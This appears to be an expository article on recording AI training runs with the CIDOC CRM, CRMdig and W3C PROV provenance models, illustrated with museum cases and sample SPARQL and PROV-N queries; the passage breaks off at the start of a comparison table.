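# Recording AI training runs as events with CIDOC CRM and W3C PROV, and where the museum model fails

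## Event records and the stages of a training run

A provenance record is a structured account of the people, things and processes that produced something. Museums keep them for paintings and excavated objects, archives for bodies of documents, and scientists for data sets. The museum community's formal model for these records is the CIDOC Conceptual Reference Model (CIDOC CRM), which describes the past as events that connect people, things, places and times. CRMdig extends it to digital objects. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a separate family of provenance standards, PROV, in 2013.

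AI developers face a comparable task in describing training runs. A training run adjusts the numbers inside an AI model by computation on data. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, a run can last for months, pass through several stages and produce many intermediate versions of the model. It is an open question how much of a standard designed for statues and manuscripts applies to such a process.

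### The catalogue card and the event record

The simplest museum record is a card that lists an object's creator, date, size and inventory number. *Lady with Unicorn*, the online entry for a portrait at the Galleria Borghese in Rome, opens much like this. It gives Raphael as the artist, 371 as the inventory number and 67 by 56 cm as the dimensions. Only the medium, "Originally oil on panel", suggests a more complicated past, which Marina Minozzi describes in a longer text in the same entry. Arranging her account by date produces an event-centred record, in which facts are attached to events rather than directly to the painting.

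| Date | Event | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1504 and 1509 (disputed) | Painting of the portrait | Raphael, according to most scholars |
| Unknown | Repainting as St Catherine, with a spiked wheel over the unicorn and a heavy cloak | A later painter, perhaps Giovanni Antonio Sogliani |
| 1833 | Inventory entry as a St Catherine of the "School of Perugino" | Compilers of the Borghese inventory |
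| 1902 | Purchase | The Italian state |
| 1927 | Attribution to Raphael | Roberto Longhi |
| 1933 | X-ray examination, which shows a figure beneath | Achille Bertini Calosso, the gallery's director |
| 1934–1936 | Destruction of the panel, transfer of the paint to a new support, removal of the repainting | Augusto Cecconi Principi |
| 1959–1960 | New X-rays, which show a dog beneath the unicorn | Central Institute for Restoration |

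From this record, but not from the card, a historian can work out that a visitor in 1900 saw a saint with a wheel, because the repainting still covered the unicorn. The 1930s restoration also explains why the sitter still has the wheel and a palm leaf in Royal Collection Trust's *Portrait of a Girl*, a photograph from between about 1853 and 1876. Someone with only two flat cards, one for a St Catherine and one for a lady with a unicorn, would have little reason to connect them. A laboratory that planned to date the wood could also see from the record that there was no point, since the present support is not Raphael's.

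The order of events also matters for the attribution. In 1916 a critic named Cantalamessa inferred from inconsistencies of style that a later painter had changed the painting's subject, and in 1927 Longhi attributed the work to Raphael. The X-rays were taken in 1933, so they tested an idea about the repainting that scholars had already formed by eye. An idea tested this way deserves more weight than an explanation made to fit the X-rays afterwards.

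Not everyone accepts the attribution to Raphael. Freedberg and Dussler attributed the work to Ridolfo del Ghirlandaio, and Ragghianti attributed it to Francesco Granacci. A card has room for one creator, or at best a name with a question mark. An event record treats each attribution as a dated act by a named scholar, so it can include both Longhi's and Ragghianti's without the compiler having to choose between them.

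*Definition of the CIDOC Conceptual Reference Model* (Bekiari, Bruseker and colleagues, 2026) treats many card fields as "shortcuts". "Has current owner", for example, links a thing directly to a person or institution. It abbreviates a longer path, from the thing to an acquisition event and from that event to the new owner. The path always implies the short statement, but it generally cannot be recovered from that statement. When a field describes a current state, someone also has to delete it once that state changes, whereas the purchase of 1902 remains a fact whatever happens to the painting next.

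Recording events takes more work, and Bekiari and colleagues accept that a working database may leave them out to save storage or response time. A register might hold a person's father, mother, birthplace and date of birth without an entry for the birth that connects them. They argue that designers should know which questions they will be unable to answer if they leave events out.

### Three standards

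Work on CIDOC CRM began in 1996 under the documentation committee of the International Council of Museums (CIDOC, from its French name). A Special Interest Group (SIG) has developed it since 2000. It is also an international standard, ISO 21127, whose 2023 edition corresponds to the community's version 7.1.3, according to CIDOC CRM SIG's *ISO 21127:2023 has been released* (2024). Version 7.4, dated August 2026, has 81 classes (kinds of thing) and 160 properties (named relations between two things). In mid-August 2026, CIDOC CRM SIG's *Versions of the CIDOC-CRM* still gave 7.1.3 as the official release, did not yet list 7.4, and marked the 7.3 series as drafts not intended for implementation. A developer building on the standard would therefore start from 7.1.3.

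The central idea of CIDOC CRM is a network of people and things that meet. Bekiari and colleagues illustrate it with the German scholar Johann Joachim Winckelmann, who saw the Laocoön sculpture in the Vatican in 1755 and described it in a book of 1764. The sculpture is widely thought to be a copy of a lost Greek original, so information passed from the original to the copy, then to Winckelmann, then to his book. A chain of meetings is enough to trace it. The editors say they want to set out the logic of what museums already document, not prescribe what they should document. An AI company that adopted CIDOC CRM would therefore have a way to structure its records, but the model wouldn't require it to keep any.

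CRMdig came out of two European research projects, CASPAR and 3D-COFORM (CIDOC CRM SIG, *CRMdig Home*). In 2021 the group's own issue list described it as "idle for far too long" (CIDOC CRM SIG, *CRMdig update*). Version 5.0 followed in October 2025, with 14 classes and 22 properties. Doerr, Kritsotaki and colleagues (2025) write in *Definition of the CRMdig v 5.0* that it covers the production of digitised objects and of synthetic representations such as 3D models. They claim an advantage over rival schemes because CRMdig also covers the physical measurement at the start, such as scanning a statue. That advantage matters less for a training run, which begins with files.

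PROV has a wider scope. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Four of the twelve PROV documents are W3C Recommendations, the consortium's full standards. They set out a data model, a web vocabulary, a notation and rules for checking that a record is valid. An earlier W3C group had asked for eight capabilities, including support for versioning, derivation and reproducibility. *PROV-Overview* states that PROV supports all eight, though some only through extension points, where users must add what they need. Martin Doerr, an editor of CIDOC CRM and a contributor to CRMdig, sat on the PROV working group, so people working on the museum and web models have long known of each other's work. Even so, harmonising with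 PROV's vocabulary was still on the CRMdig to-do list in 2021.

### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them.

Data preparation comes first, and the decisions made during it shape the model before training updates any weights. Engineers collect text, code and other material, remove duplicates, filter out what they consider poor or harmful, and decide how much of each kind to use. They also split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

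Pre-training usually starts from random weights. The computer takes a batch, a group of examples that it processes together, and the model assigns a probability to each next token. The loss measures how badly it did:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted. A confident wrong guess makes the loss large. The computer then works out the gradient, g, which gives the direction in which the loss would rise fastest, and moves the weights the other way. One such update is an optimiser step. In its simplest form it is

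w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w stands for the weights, t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Pre-training repeats this a very large number of times. Most optimisers in practice also keep running averages of earlier gradients. These averages form the optimiser's state, and they affect the next step, so two copies with identical weights can continue differently if their optimiser states differ.

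For that reason a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, often includes the optimiser's state as well. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals so that when a machine fails, they can go back to the last one and lose only the steps since then. They may also go back by choice, for example when the loss suddenly jumps, and continue with a lower learning rate or without the suspect data.

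Later-stage training on selected data, which many engineers call mid-training, applies the same kind of update to a smaller, better collection, perhaps with more mathematics, code or long documents. Supervised fine-tuning follows. It trains the model on requests paired with good answers, written by people or other models, so that the model learns to produce similar answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers. A program, a person or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The data do not exist when the stage begins, because each version of the weights helps to produce the text that changes it into the next version. A record that listed only the data sets prepared in advance would omit most of what the model learned from during this stage.

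The history can also branch and rejoin. Merging combines the weights of two or more checkpoints with the same structure, in the simplest case by a weighted average, w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, where α is a number between 0 and 1. In distillation, engineers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which has its own training history. Neither step has a fixed place in the sequence, and a project may use both several times or not at all.

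Release is the last stage, and it can change the object again. The developer may round the weights to fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run, and may add standing instructions and filters. Later, the developer can replace the weights and keep the same product name.

Unlike the Borghese panel, a checkpoint survives the next alteration if someone keeps the file. A run is still hard to document because there are so many alterations, and because much of the evidence is in logs that the company has no duty or wish to publish.

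### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It covers the developer, date and version, the intended uses, the training and evaluation data, the test results and the known limits. Frontier developers now also publish system cards, which are often very long and report what a model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what safeguards surround it. A system card typically has a few paragraphs on training itself, giving the broad sources of data, a cutoff date and the names of the main methods.

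Both give much more detail than a museum card but have the same form, with most facts attached to the name of the released model. A reader can seldom find out whether a given safety test used the released weights or an earlier checkpoint, which model wrote the synthetic training examples, or whether the developer removed a faulty data set before or after training on it. These are the same kinds of questions as those about the visitor in 1900 and the age of the wood. Secrecy explains some of the missing information, and a few open projects do publish intermediate checkpoints and training logs. But even a company willing to disclose everything would find no place under the usual headings for a dated sequence of changes.

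An event record has such a place, provided that a training run is the sort of process the standards describe. There are two reasons to doubt that it is. First, things in CIDOC CRM are supposed to keep a recognisable identity between events, and it is not obvious whether weights that change at every step are one thing or many. Second, although CIDOC CRM does not require an event to produce the same result if repeated, Doerr and colleagues define a software execution in CRMdig as a task completely determined by its digital input, the software and the general properties of the device. A run spread over thousands of chips may not meet that definition.

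### Existing proposals

A short search found no published proposal to describe a frontier training run in CIDOC CRM, though one may exist, since the museum community has taken an interest in AI. The minutes of a CIDOC CRM SIG meeting list an item on a "Manuscript-AI ontological framework", and *Artificial Intelligence and Ontologies for the Management of Heritage Digital Twins Data* (2024) combines AI with a formal model of digital twins, which are digital counterparts of heritage objects. In that paper, AI helps to analyse heritage data and make predictions from it, which is a different subject from how developers made the AI.

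Heritage institutions have experience in recording digital processes. *A Proposal for a FAIR Management of 3D Data in Cultural Heritage* (2024) presents an application profile, a set of rules that adapts a general model to a particular use, for digitising museum objects. One module describes the object in CIDOC CRM terms, and another uses CIDOC CRM with CRMdig to describe the digitisation steps. *CHAD-KG* (2025), a related database of objects and digitisation records, cites earlier work that used PROV for 3D capture. Both families of standards can evidently represent a chain of files and processing steps, at least at the scale of a museum project.

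Archivists call records of how a process was carried out "paradata". The term began in survey research, where computers could log the keystrokes of people filling in questionnaires, and spread to heritage visualisation. Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023) apply it to AI in *Positioning paradata*. Their adopted definition includes the procedures and tools used to create or process information and the people who did the work. Read literally, that would cover a training run. However, they focus on archivists who apply an AI tool to a collection and must account for the result, so they treat the AI as a finished instrument. They also report that Mark Mudge, who works in heritage visualisation, considers the term needless jargon for what others call provenance, although he wants the same documentation.

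Work applying archival provenance to AI has mostly dealt with training data. Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued in 2020 that machine learning practitioners should learn from how archives collect and document material. Archival provenance keeps one creator's records together and in their original order, so that readers can interpret each record in light of the others. Web-scale data collection does roughly the opposite. The archival approach can identify people whom a list of licences omits, such as annotators and the subjects of the data, but it is much less useful for documenting what happens to the weights afterwards.

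Two schemes come closer to describing the model itself. SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP* (2025) is a European application profile for describing machine-learning models, their data sets, the quality measured on those data sets and the papers that cite them, with terms added from the EU's AI Act. It extends a vocabulary for data catalogues, and its records are closer to catalogue entries than to histories. *AI Model Passport* (2025) proposes a traceability framework for AI in health. It draws on guidelines that call for tracking data origins, processing steps, training and evaluation so that others can audit the system. Of the published schemes, it is the nearest to a training history, but it addresses medical models and the documentation needs of health care. Describing a frontier run in CIDOC CRM is therefore new, and the group that maintains the standard has not endorsed it.

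## How CIDOC CRM and CRMdig describe the making of an object

CIDOC CRM separates things that happen, such as the restoration of the Borghese portrait in the 1930s, from things that last, such as the portrait, its restorer and the gallery. Most of the model follows from this division, and CRMdig applies the same division to files and computers.

### A network of meetings

In CIDOC CRM, class codes start with E and property codes start with P. An E2 Temporal Entity is anything that happens over a limited stretch of time. An E77 Persistent Item is anything that keeps a recognisable identity from one event to the next. Bekiari and colleagues declare the two classes disjoint, so nothing can belong to both.

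Persistent items and temporal entities differ in how they relate to time. A sheet of paper is wholly present at every moment of its existence, but a reading of it never is, because at any moment part of the reading is over and the rest is still to come. A persistent item can also change and remain the same thing, as the Great Sphinx did when it lost part of its nose. An event cannot happen twice. If a process stops and later starts again, Bekiari and colleagues count two temporal entities, which affects how to record computations that crash and restart.

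Persistent items are connected through events. The property P12 "occurred in the presence of" links an event to anything present, even if it did nothing, like a deckchair at the sinking of the Titanic. Presence places an item somewhere within a certain time and makes influence possible. Information can pass to a person or a new carrier only if the information and the recipient are present in the same event. The link between the lost Greek sculpture and Winckelmann's book depends on this rule.

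The same pattern helps with dating, since nothing can take part in an event before it exists. The 1833 inventory lists the Borghese portrait as a St Catherine, so the undated repainting must have happened by then. Historians already reason this way, and a computer can do the same if the record includes the events.

### Who, when, where, with what and how

An E5 Event is a distinct, bounded process, such as a birth, a battle or an earthquake, that affects persistent items. An E7 Activity is an event that someone carries out intentionally, and it can be as short as opening a door or as long as building a settlement. An E39 Actor is a person or group, such as a museum or a company, that can perform intentional actions for which someone may be held responsible. Bekiari and colleagues illustrate the main properties with similar examples.

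| Question | Property | Points to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | P14 carried out by | E39 Actor | Painting of the Sistine Chapel → Michelangelo, in the role of master craftsman |
| When? | P4 has time-span | E52 Time-Span | Yalta Conference → the time-span of the conference |
| Where? | P7 took place at | E53 Place | French Revolution → the area of France in 1789 |
| With what? | P16 used specific object | E70 Thing | Writing of the definition of P16 → Nicholas Crofts's computer |
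| How? | P33 used specific technique | E29 Design or Procedure | Rebuilding of the Reichstag → plans by Foster and Partners |

P14 implies causal or legal responsibility. A weaker property, P11 "had participant", covers people who were merely involved, so it can link a sitter to the painting of her portrait without making her its author. A person's role is recorded on the link between actor and activity, so the same person can be a craftsman in one entry and a buyer in another.

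P4 points to the real time-span, whose exact dates may be unknown. The compiler can date it in two ways. P82 "at some time within" suits the Borghese portrait, which Raphael or someone else painted at some time between 1504 and 1509. P81 "ongoing throughout" is stronger, because it means the activity was under way for the whole stated period.

Places can be as vague or as exact as the evidence. If one document puts an event in a city and another puts it in a particular building there, the two do not conflict. An event can also occupy several separate places, as a computation spread over two data centres would. P8 "took place on or within" is for cases where the object in which something took place matters more than its position on a map. For instance, the parties to the armistices of 1918 and 1940 signed them in the same railway carriage.

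P16 covers anything essential to the activity or its outcome, including raw materials, moulds and software. Another field records the mode of use. For example, Crofts's computer was used as a typing tool and a storage medium. An immaterial thing counts as used only if something that carries it is present, so using a program requires a machine with a copy of it.

An E29 Design or Procedure is a documented plan, such as a musical score or a set of architectural drawings. P33 links an activity to one particular plan, while P32 "used general technique" covers methods with a general name, such as gold-plating or embroidery. People may follow a plan only in part, or never carry it out, as with Leonardo's flying machines. Bekiari and colleagues therefore keep the relation between a plan and its product loose. Likewise, a written training plan would not show that engineers had followed it.

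### Physical things and conceptual objects

A second strict division applies to things that last: no item can be both an E18 Physical Thing and an E28 Conceptual Object. A physical thing has a relatively stable material form and exists until someone or something destroys it. A conceptual object is a product of the mind or other data that people produce, such as a poem, a theory or a data set. It can exist on many carriers at once, and it ends only when the last carrier and the last memory of it are gone.

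Rodin's *The Thinker* shows why the distinction is useful. There are more than 20 casts, some of different sizes, and Rodin usually made only the model, not the bronze. The casts share a surface shape, which justifies exhibiting them as works by Rodin. In CIDOC CRM, that shape is a conceptual object, and each bronze is a physical thing that shows it.

Physical things and conceptual objects also come into existence through different events. An E12 Production results in a physical thing, linked by P108 "has produced". An E65 Creation results in a conceptual object, linked by P94 "has created". One event can belong to both classes, even though nothing can be both a physical thing and a conceptual object. Bekiari and colleagues give the example of Rembrandt's work in 1658 on the seventh state of an etching, which altered a physical thing and created a new image.

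CIDOC CRM treats files as conceptual objects. Its class E73 Information Object, which falls under E28, includes data sets, program code and algorithms. The disk that holds a file is physical, and the property P128 "carries" links the disk to the file. If a company wiped a checkpoint from one server, the checkpoint would still exist as long as another server had a copy.

### What CRMdig adds

CRMdig class codes start with D and property codes start with L. Doerr and colleagues define a D1 Digital Object as an identifiable immaterial item that a set of bit sequences can represent. Changing any bit produces a new D1, which is a strict rule for something like a model in training. Digital objects can contain other digital objects. For example, the content of a DVD, an XML file on it and a single element of that file are three digital objects linked by the property "is composed of". D14 Software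 is a kind of digital object.

Two classes cover the hardware. A D8 Digital Device is a material item that can process or produce digital objects, such as a computer, a scanner or a camera. A D13 Digital Information Carrier is a material item designed to store digital objects, whether or not it holds any.

The central event class is D7 Digital Machine Event. A person intentionally starts the event, which runs on a device immediately or after a delay and creates a new digital object on that person's behalf. D7 is a subclass of both Creation and Modification. This makes sense because the event creates a file, which is immaterial, and modifies the physical disk where the file is stored.

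CRMdig defines several kinds of machine event. A D10 Software Execution is the running of a program or a series of operations as a single, fully determined task. A D3 Formal Derivation is a software execution that makes one digital object from another by a deterministic algorithm and keeps some of what the original represents, such as resizing a photograph or correcting its colours. A D11 Digital Measurement Event records physical properties of the world, so the surroundings are supposed to affect the result, whereas D10 requires that they do not. When a digital camera takes a picture and converts it with configurable software, the event belongs to both D10 and D11. Copying a file from one device to another is a D12 Data Transfer Event, which normally leaves the digital object unchanged.

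Six properties do most of the work of describing a machine event.

| Property | Applies to | Points to | More general property |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10 had input | D7 Digital Machine Event | D1 Digital Object | P16 used specific object |
| L11 had output | D7 Digital Machine Event | D1 Digital Object | P94 has created |
| L12 happened on device | D7 Digital Machine Event | D8 Digital Device | P12 occurred in the presence of |
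| L23 used software or firmware | D7 Digital Machine Event | D14 Software | P16 used specific object |
| L13 used parameters | D10 Software Execution | D1 Digital Object | L10 had input |
| L24 created logfile | D10 Software Execution | D1 Digital Object | L11 had output |

The last column affects what a search finds. Every logfile is also an output, so a search for everything a program produced returns its logs along with its results. L12 is under P12, not P16, so a search for everything an activity used returns the data and the software but not the computer. L13 applies only to software executions. The exposure settings of a plain measurement, such as a photograph, would go under the more general L10.

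The more general properties also keep CRMdig compatible with CIDOC CRM. L21 "used as derivation source" belongs to D3 and is among the most specific properties in CRMdig, but each of the following statements implies the next:

L21(x, y) ⇒ L2(x, y) ⇒ L10(x, y) ⇒ P16(x, y) ⇒ P12(x, y)

If event x used file y as its derivation source, then y was a source for x, an input to x, a thing x used, and a thing present at x. A museum's search software that has only the CIDOC CRM properties can therefore still find the file if it applies these rules. Doerr and colleagues present this as a main advantage over rival models, which software cannot query in this way through a more general standard.

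CRMdig 5.0 is not easy to apply to new material, however. Only one class, D2 Digitization Process, has anything in the field for examples, and that is a fragment: "A mummy CT, a statue scanned, a manuscript page…". The example fields of the properties contain only dots, and the fields for how many values a property may have are empty. In CIDOC CRM, Bekiari and colleagues warn readers not to infer meaning from the name of a class or property, and rely on definitions with examples. In CRMdig, L2 "used as source" applies to a digital object "used as a source, software essential for the performance". Without an example, an engineer could reasonably wonder whether that means the training data, the training program or both.

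The logic has at least one serious error. The axiom for D7 is D7(x) ⇒ D11(x), which would make every machine event a measurement of the physical world. The document also includes D11(x) ⇒ D7(x), so the two classes would be identical. The intended parent is almost certainly E11 Modification, which appears in the list just above. A careful reader will notice the error, but a programmer who copies the axioms directly into a database will reproduce it.

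### What the 3D model depicts

A published example from an earlier version of CRMdig makes up for some of the empty fields. Doerr and Theodoridou (2011), in *CRMdig*, describe the digitisation of an ivory panel of the Ascension of Christ at the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London, number A.15-1955. A project team digitised the panel with two techniques and processed the results. The record has two digitisation events, six processing events, intermediate files and two final 3D models.

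Suppose that someone finds one of the 3D models and wants to know what it shows. The model's own metadata may not mention the panel at all. But the model came from a processing event, which used an earlier file, and so on back to a digitisation event, which does name the panel. A program can walk back along this chain. Doerr and Theodoridou used version 2.5 of CRMdig. Reconstructed with the properties of version 5.0, the path is:

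```
3D model
  ← L22 created derivative ──────── processing event (D3)
  ── L21 used as derivation source → earlier file (D1)
       (repeat these two steps back to the first file)
first file (D9)
  ← L20 has created ─────────────── digitisation event (D2)
  ── L1 digitized ────────────────→ ivory panel A.15-1955 (E18)
  ── P62 depicts ─────────────────→ Jesus Christ
```

D9 Data Object is the class for structured data from measurements. In SPARQL, a common query language for this kind of database, the whole walk fits on one line (leaving out the prefixes that say where each term comes from):

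```
:model  (^L22/L21)+ / ^L20 / L1 / P62  ?subject
```

The sign ^ means "follow this property backwards", the slash means "then", and the plus sign means "one or more times". The question mark indicates what the database has to find.

The query also works in the other direction. To find everything about Jesus Christ, the user fixes the subject and leaves the file open:

```
?file  (^L22/L21)* / ^L20 / L1 / P62  :JesusChrist
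```

The asterisk means "zero or more times", so the answer includes the first scans as well as the intermediate files and the finished models. The museum states once that the panel depicts Christ, and the query finds the files through the chain linking them to the panel, so nobody has to label each file with his name. Doerr and Theodoridou contrast this with copying the statement "digitised from panel A.15-1955" into the metadata of every file. Such copies would identify the panel but not show that the files depict Christ. If a curator later identified another figure on the panel, one new statement would make every file findable under that name.

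The inference depends on Doerr and Theodoridou's assumption that the processing events are "subject preserving", meaning that each result depicts the same physical object as its source. The compiler has to judge whether this holds. Adjusting a photograph's contrast meets the condition, but counting its colours to make a chart does not, even though the chart is also derived from the photograph. Cropping is harder to judge. A detail of the panel's border still shows the panel but not Christ, so inferring "digitised the panel" would be sound, but inferring "depicts Christ" would not.

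The answer to the second query, which Doerr and Theodoridou call exhaustive, is complete only if the record contains every link. The project's software saved each intermediate result and its provenance data in a shared repository as soon as a step was complete, so the record did not depend on people writing everything down later. But if a colleague downloaded a scan, edited it at home and uploaded the result as a new file, the record would lack the link between the two files, and the query would miss the new file and everything derived from it.

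### Tracing a faulty camera

The record can also reveal problems with equipment. Doerr and Theodoridou imagine someone who notices the same damaged pixels in several images that came from different processes. The obvious suspect is a shared device. The first line below finds the camera behind a damaged image, and the second finds every file that descends from that camera's output:

```
:damagedImage  ^L20 / L12  ?camera .
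?file  (^L22/L21)* / ^L20 / L12  ?camera .
```

If several damaged images lead to the same camera, the suspicion becomes much stronger. The second line is then the most important, because it also finds 3D models whose shape the bad pixels may have distorted, even if the pixels themselves are no longer visible. A developer who found a faulty chip or a corrupted data file would want to ask the same kind of question about checkpoints.

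Devices change over time, so dates matter too. Within weeks of the Hubble Space Telescope's launch, its images showed a serious fault in the optics, which astronauts corrected in December 1993. A search for affected images should therefore use the time-span of each observation to exclude any made after the correction. Astronomers could compensate for much of the error with image processing because it was stable and well understood. A good record helps people decide whether to repair or discard affected results.

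The answer is more precise when the compiler has divided the work more finely. *Bridging the Provenance Knowledge Gap Between 3D Digitization and Semantic Interpretation* (2025) describes a more complicated case, a charred beam from Notre-Dame de Paris. The beam, Timber 4076, is 4.88 metres long, and its tree rings date it to 1165. After the fire of 2019, workers removed it from the cathedral in three pieces. Researchers photographed each piece with six cameras on an arch, turned it over and photographed it again. Software built a 3D model of each piece, and the team assembled the three models into one.

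CRMdig would allow someone compiling the record to treat all this photography as one measurement event, as three (one for each piece), as six (one for each round), or as 36 (one for each camera in each round). CIDOC CRM's P9 "consists of" can place smaller events inside larger ones, so a record can combine these options. But a record with only one large event on "the arch" would not show which of the six cameras had the damaged pixels.

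The combined model also shows a limit of tracing the chain backwards. Each digitisation event leads to a piece of wood, so the query returns three pieces rather than the whole beam, Timber 4076. A person can see that the pieces make up the beam, but the database must also record that each one is part of it. Training runs also combine several sources into one product, but each source's contribution is much harder to see than the join between two pieces of wood.

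### Keeping rival accounts

Museum records grow for decades, and many people add to them. To make this workable, Bekiari and colleagues follow a principle of monotonicity: a correct new statement should not invalidate the statements already in the record or the conclusions that follow from them. In symbols, if K is the original set of statements and K′ is a larger set that includes it, then

K ⊆ K′ ⇒ C(K) ⊆ C(K′)

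where C(K) is everything that follows from K. Knowledge can grow without anyone having to recheck all the old conclusions.

The principle shapes the classes. A cataloguer who is unsure what an excavated lump is can enter it as a physical object. If a specialist later recognises it as a fossil, the first entry is still true, because every biological object is a physical object. For the same reason, CIDOC CRM has no leftover classes such as "Other Activity". When librarians needed a class for the practice of using a name, they could add it as a new kind of activity without reclassifying existing items. If there had been an "Other Activity" class, someone would have had to check everything in it and decide which items to move.

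Monotonicity also affects how a database records disagreements. Bekiari and colleagues' rules about how many values a property can have describe the world rather than what people know about it, so each event has exactly one time-span. In practice, they recommend making every property optional and repeatable, which allows a database to hold several proposed time-spans for the same event.

Bekiari and colleagues use King Arthur as an example. Historians dispute the basic events of his life and even whether he existed. Bekiari and colleagues advise entering him as an E21 Person if the documentation treats him as a historical figure. That entry then collects everything scholars have proposed about him. If two scholars propose different birthplaces, the compiler enters both without choosing between them. Arthur the mythological character gets a separate entry as an E28 Conceptual Object, so the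 compiler can record stories about him there without turning them into claims about a historical person.

Someone who asks the database where Arthur was born therefore gets a list of places rather than a single answer, and the software has no basis for preferring one to another. Bekiari and colleagues accept this because they regard deciding what is true as the task of scholars. The list becomes much more useful if it shows who made each claim, and the class E13 Attribute Assignment exists to record that.

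A training run might have rival accounts from a developer's first report, its later correction and an outside investigation. Under the museum's approach, the record would keep both the original claim and the correction. A reader could then see what the developer believed when it made a decision, even if that belief was wrong.

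## How W3C PROV describes it, and the tools that capture it from training jobs

W3C designed PROV to let computer systems exchange provenance that they keep in different formats. Its core has only three types and seven relations, and anyone can add terms for a particular field. PROV suits training runs because the software that trains a model can also write the record during the run. Several research groups have built tools that do this.

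### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines PROV's data model. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a car, a file or an idea, and it can be real or imaginary. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. Examples include editing a file and the plane crash that destroyed a Picasso painting. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's activity. W3C names people, organisations and running software as common kinds of agent.

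Because a PROV entity has fixed aspects, changing one of them produces a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge. The drive uses one entity, "car in Boston", and generates another, "car in Cambridge", although there is only one car. In CIDOC CRM, the car would be a single persistent item that moved. PROV is closer to CRMdig, where changing any bit of a file produces a new digital object, but PROV lets whoever compiles the record decide which aspects to fix. An engineer could treat every checkpoint as an entity, or only the versions that the company released.

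Usage is the moment when an activity begins to use an entity, and generation is the moment when it finishes producing one. Both are instants, even if reading or writing a file takes an hour. Derivation links a new entity to an older one that influenced it, as a painting derives from a canvas. Association assigns responsibility for an activity to an agent, and it can also name the plan the agent relied on. A plan is an entity that represents the steps agents intended to take. W3C sets no rules for its form, so it can be a configuration file or a page of notes. Since plans change, a record can also include the plan's history.

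The following invented example uses PROV-N, W3C's human-readable notation. It describes a run segment, which is a stretch of training between two restarts or configuration changes.

```
activity(ex:segment2, [ex:learningRate="0.0003"])
used(ex:segment2, ex:checkpoint1000)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:checkpoint2000, ex:segment2)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:checkpoint2000, ex:checkpoint1000)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:segment2, ex:trainingTeam, ex:runPlan)
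```

The training team was responsible for the segment, which started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and produced the one at step 2,000. The prefix "ex:" marks names that the compiler made up, including "learningRate", which PROV does not define. The compiler has to state the derivation separately, in the fourth line, because an activity can use something that has no effect on its product. The second line could also give the time and a role, such as "initial weights". Roles are useful because the same data set may be training material in one activity and test material in another.

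Specialization links a specific entity to a more general one. For example, the BBC news home page on 23 March 2012 is a specialization of the BBC news home page in general. Similarly, the weights a company served to its customers on a particular day could be a specialization of a product that keeps its name for years. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) states that every attribute of the general entity also belongs to the specific one. Anyone compiling a record should therefore not attach anything to the product that differs between versions, such as the training data's cutoff date.

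### Checking a record for contradictions

A PROV record can follow the notation and still contradict itself, for instance if an activity used a file before the file existed. De Nies gives rules that software can use to find such contradictions. The rules rely on five kinds of instantaneous event: the start and end of an activity, and the generation, usage and invalidation of an entity. An entity is invalidated when it stops existing or being available.

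Most of these rules put two events in order. An activity can use or generate entities only between its start and its end. An entity cannot be used before it is generated or after it is invalidated. If one entity derives from another, it must be generated strictly later. To check a record, a program can treat each event as a point and draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one. If the arrows form a circle with at least one "strictly earlier" arrow, the record is invalid, because an event would have to happen before itself. A circle without a strict arrow is acceptable, since all its events could be simultaneous.

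Suppose that a developer distils a student model from a teacher, has the student write practice answers, and then trains the teacher further on those answers. There is nothing impossible about this. But if the engineers use the same name for the teacher before and after its extra training, their record will contain these lines:

```
wasDerivedFrom(ex:student, ex:teacher)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:answers, ex:student)
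wasDerivedFrom(ex:teacher, ex:answers)
```

Writing gen for a generation event and < for "strictly earlier than", the derivation rule gives

gen(teacher) < gen(student) < gen(answers) < gen(teacher)

The record fails the check, and giving the two versions of the teacher different names fixes this. This could be the most useful application of the rules to AI, because developers often keep a model's name when they change its weights.

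Clocks on different systems may disagree, so De Nies ignores clock times and checks only the order that the relations imply. A record can pass even if a checkpoint's timestamp is earlier than the start of the segment that produced it, although a program may flag the discrepancy. Ignoring clock times is sensible for a job spread over thousands of machines, but an auditor would want to compare the timestamps as well.

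Other rules require statements about the same thing to agree. If one system records that an activity started at 16:00 and another that it ended at 18:00, software can merge the two statements. If the systems give different start times, the merge fails and the record is invalid. CIDOC CRM's editors would keep both times, as they keep King Arthur's rival birthplaces. In PROV, a company could preserve both its first report and a later correction by putting them in separate bundles, which are named sets of statements.

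Passing the check is only weak evidence that a record is accurate. An invented history passes if its events are in a possible order, and so does a true history with half its steps missing. De Nies recommends the check but doesn't require it, so software can comply with PROV without ever running it.

### PROV and CRMdig

PROV is neutral about subject matter, so it has no standard terms for a camera, a disk or a measurement, whereas CRMdig has classes for all three and links files to the physical objects they came from. PROV entities can be physical, so a PROV record could trace a 3D model back to the ivory panel at the V&A. But it would need another vocabulary to state that the scan was a measurement or that the panel depicts Christ.

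For training runs, PROV's lack of a class for devices is probably the greater drawback. One W3C example puts the computer's name in a made-up attribute, "ex:host". An engineer who wanted to find every checkpoint affected by a faulty chip would have to know what each team called that attribute. CRMdig records all use the same property for the device, L12 "happened on device".

Doerr and colleagues claim that competing models map into CRMdig without loss. Nobody appears to have published a mapping from PROV to version 5.0 that would test this. The informal comparison below gives the nearest equivalent terms. Neither W3C nor the CIDOC CRM group has endorsed it.

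| PROV | Nearest term in CRMdig or CIDOC CRM | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
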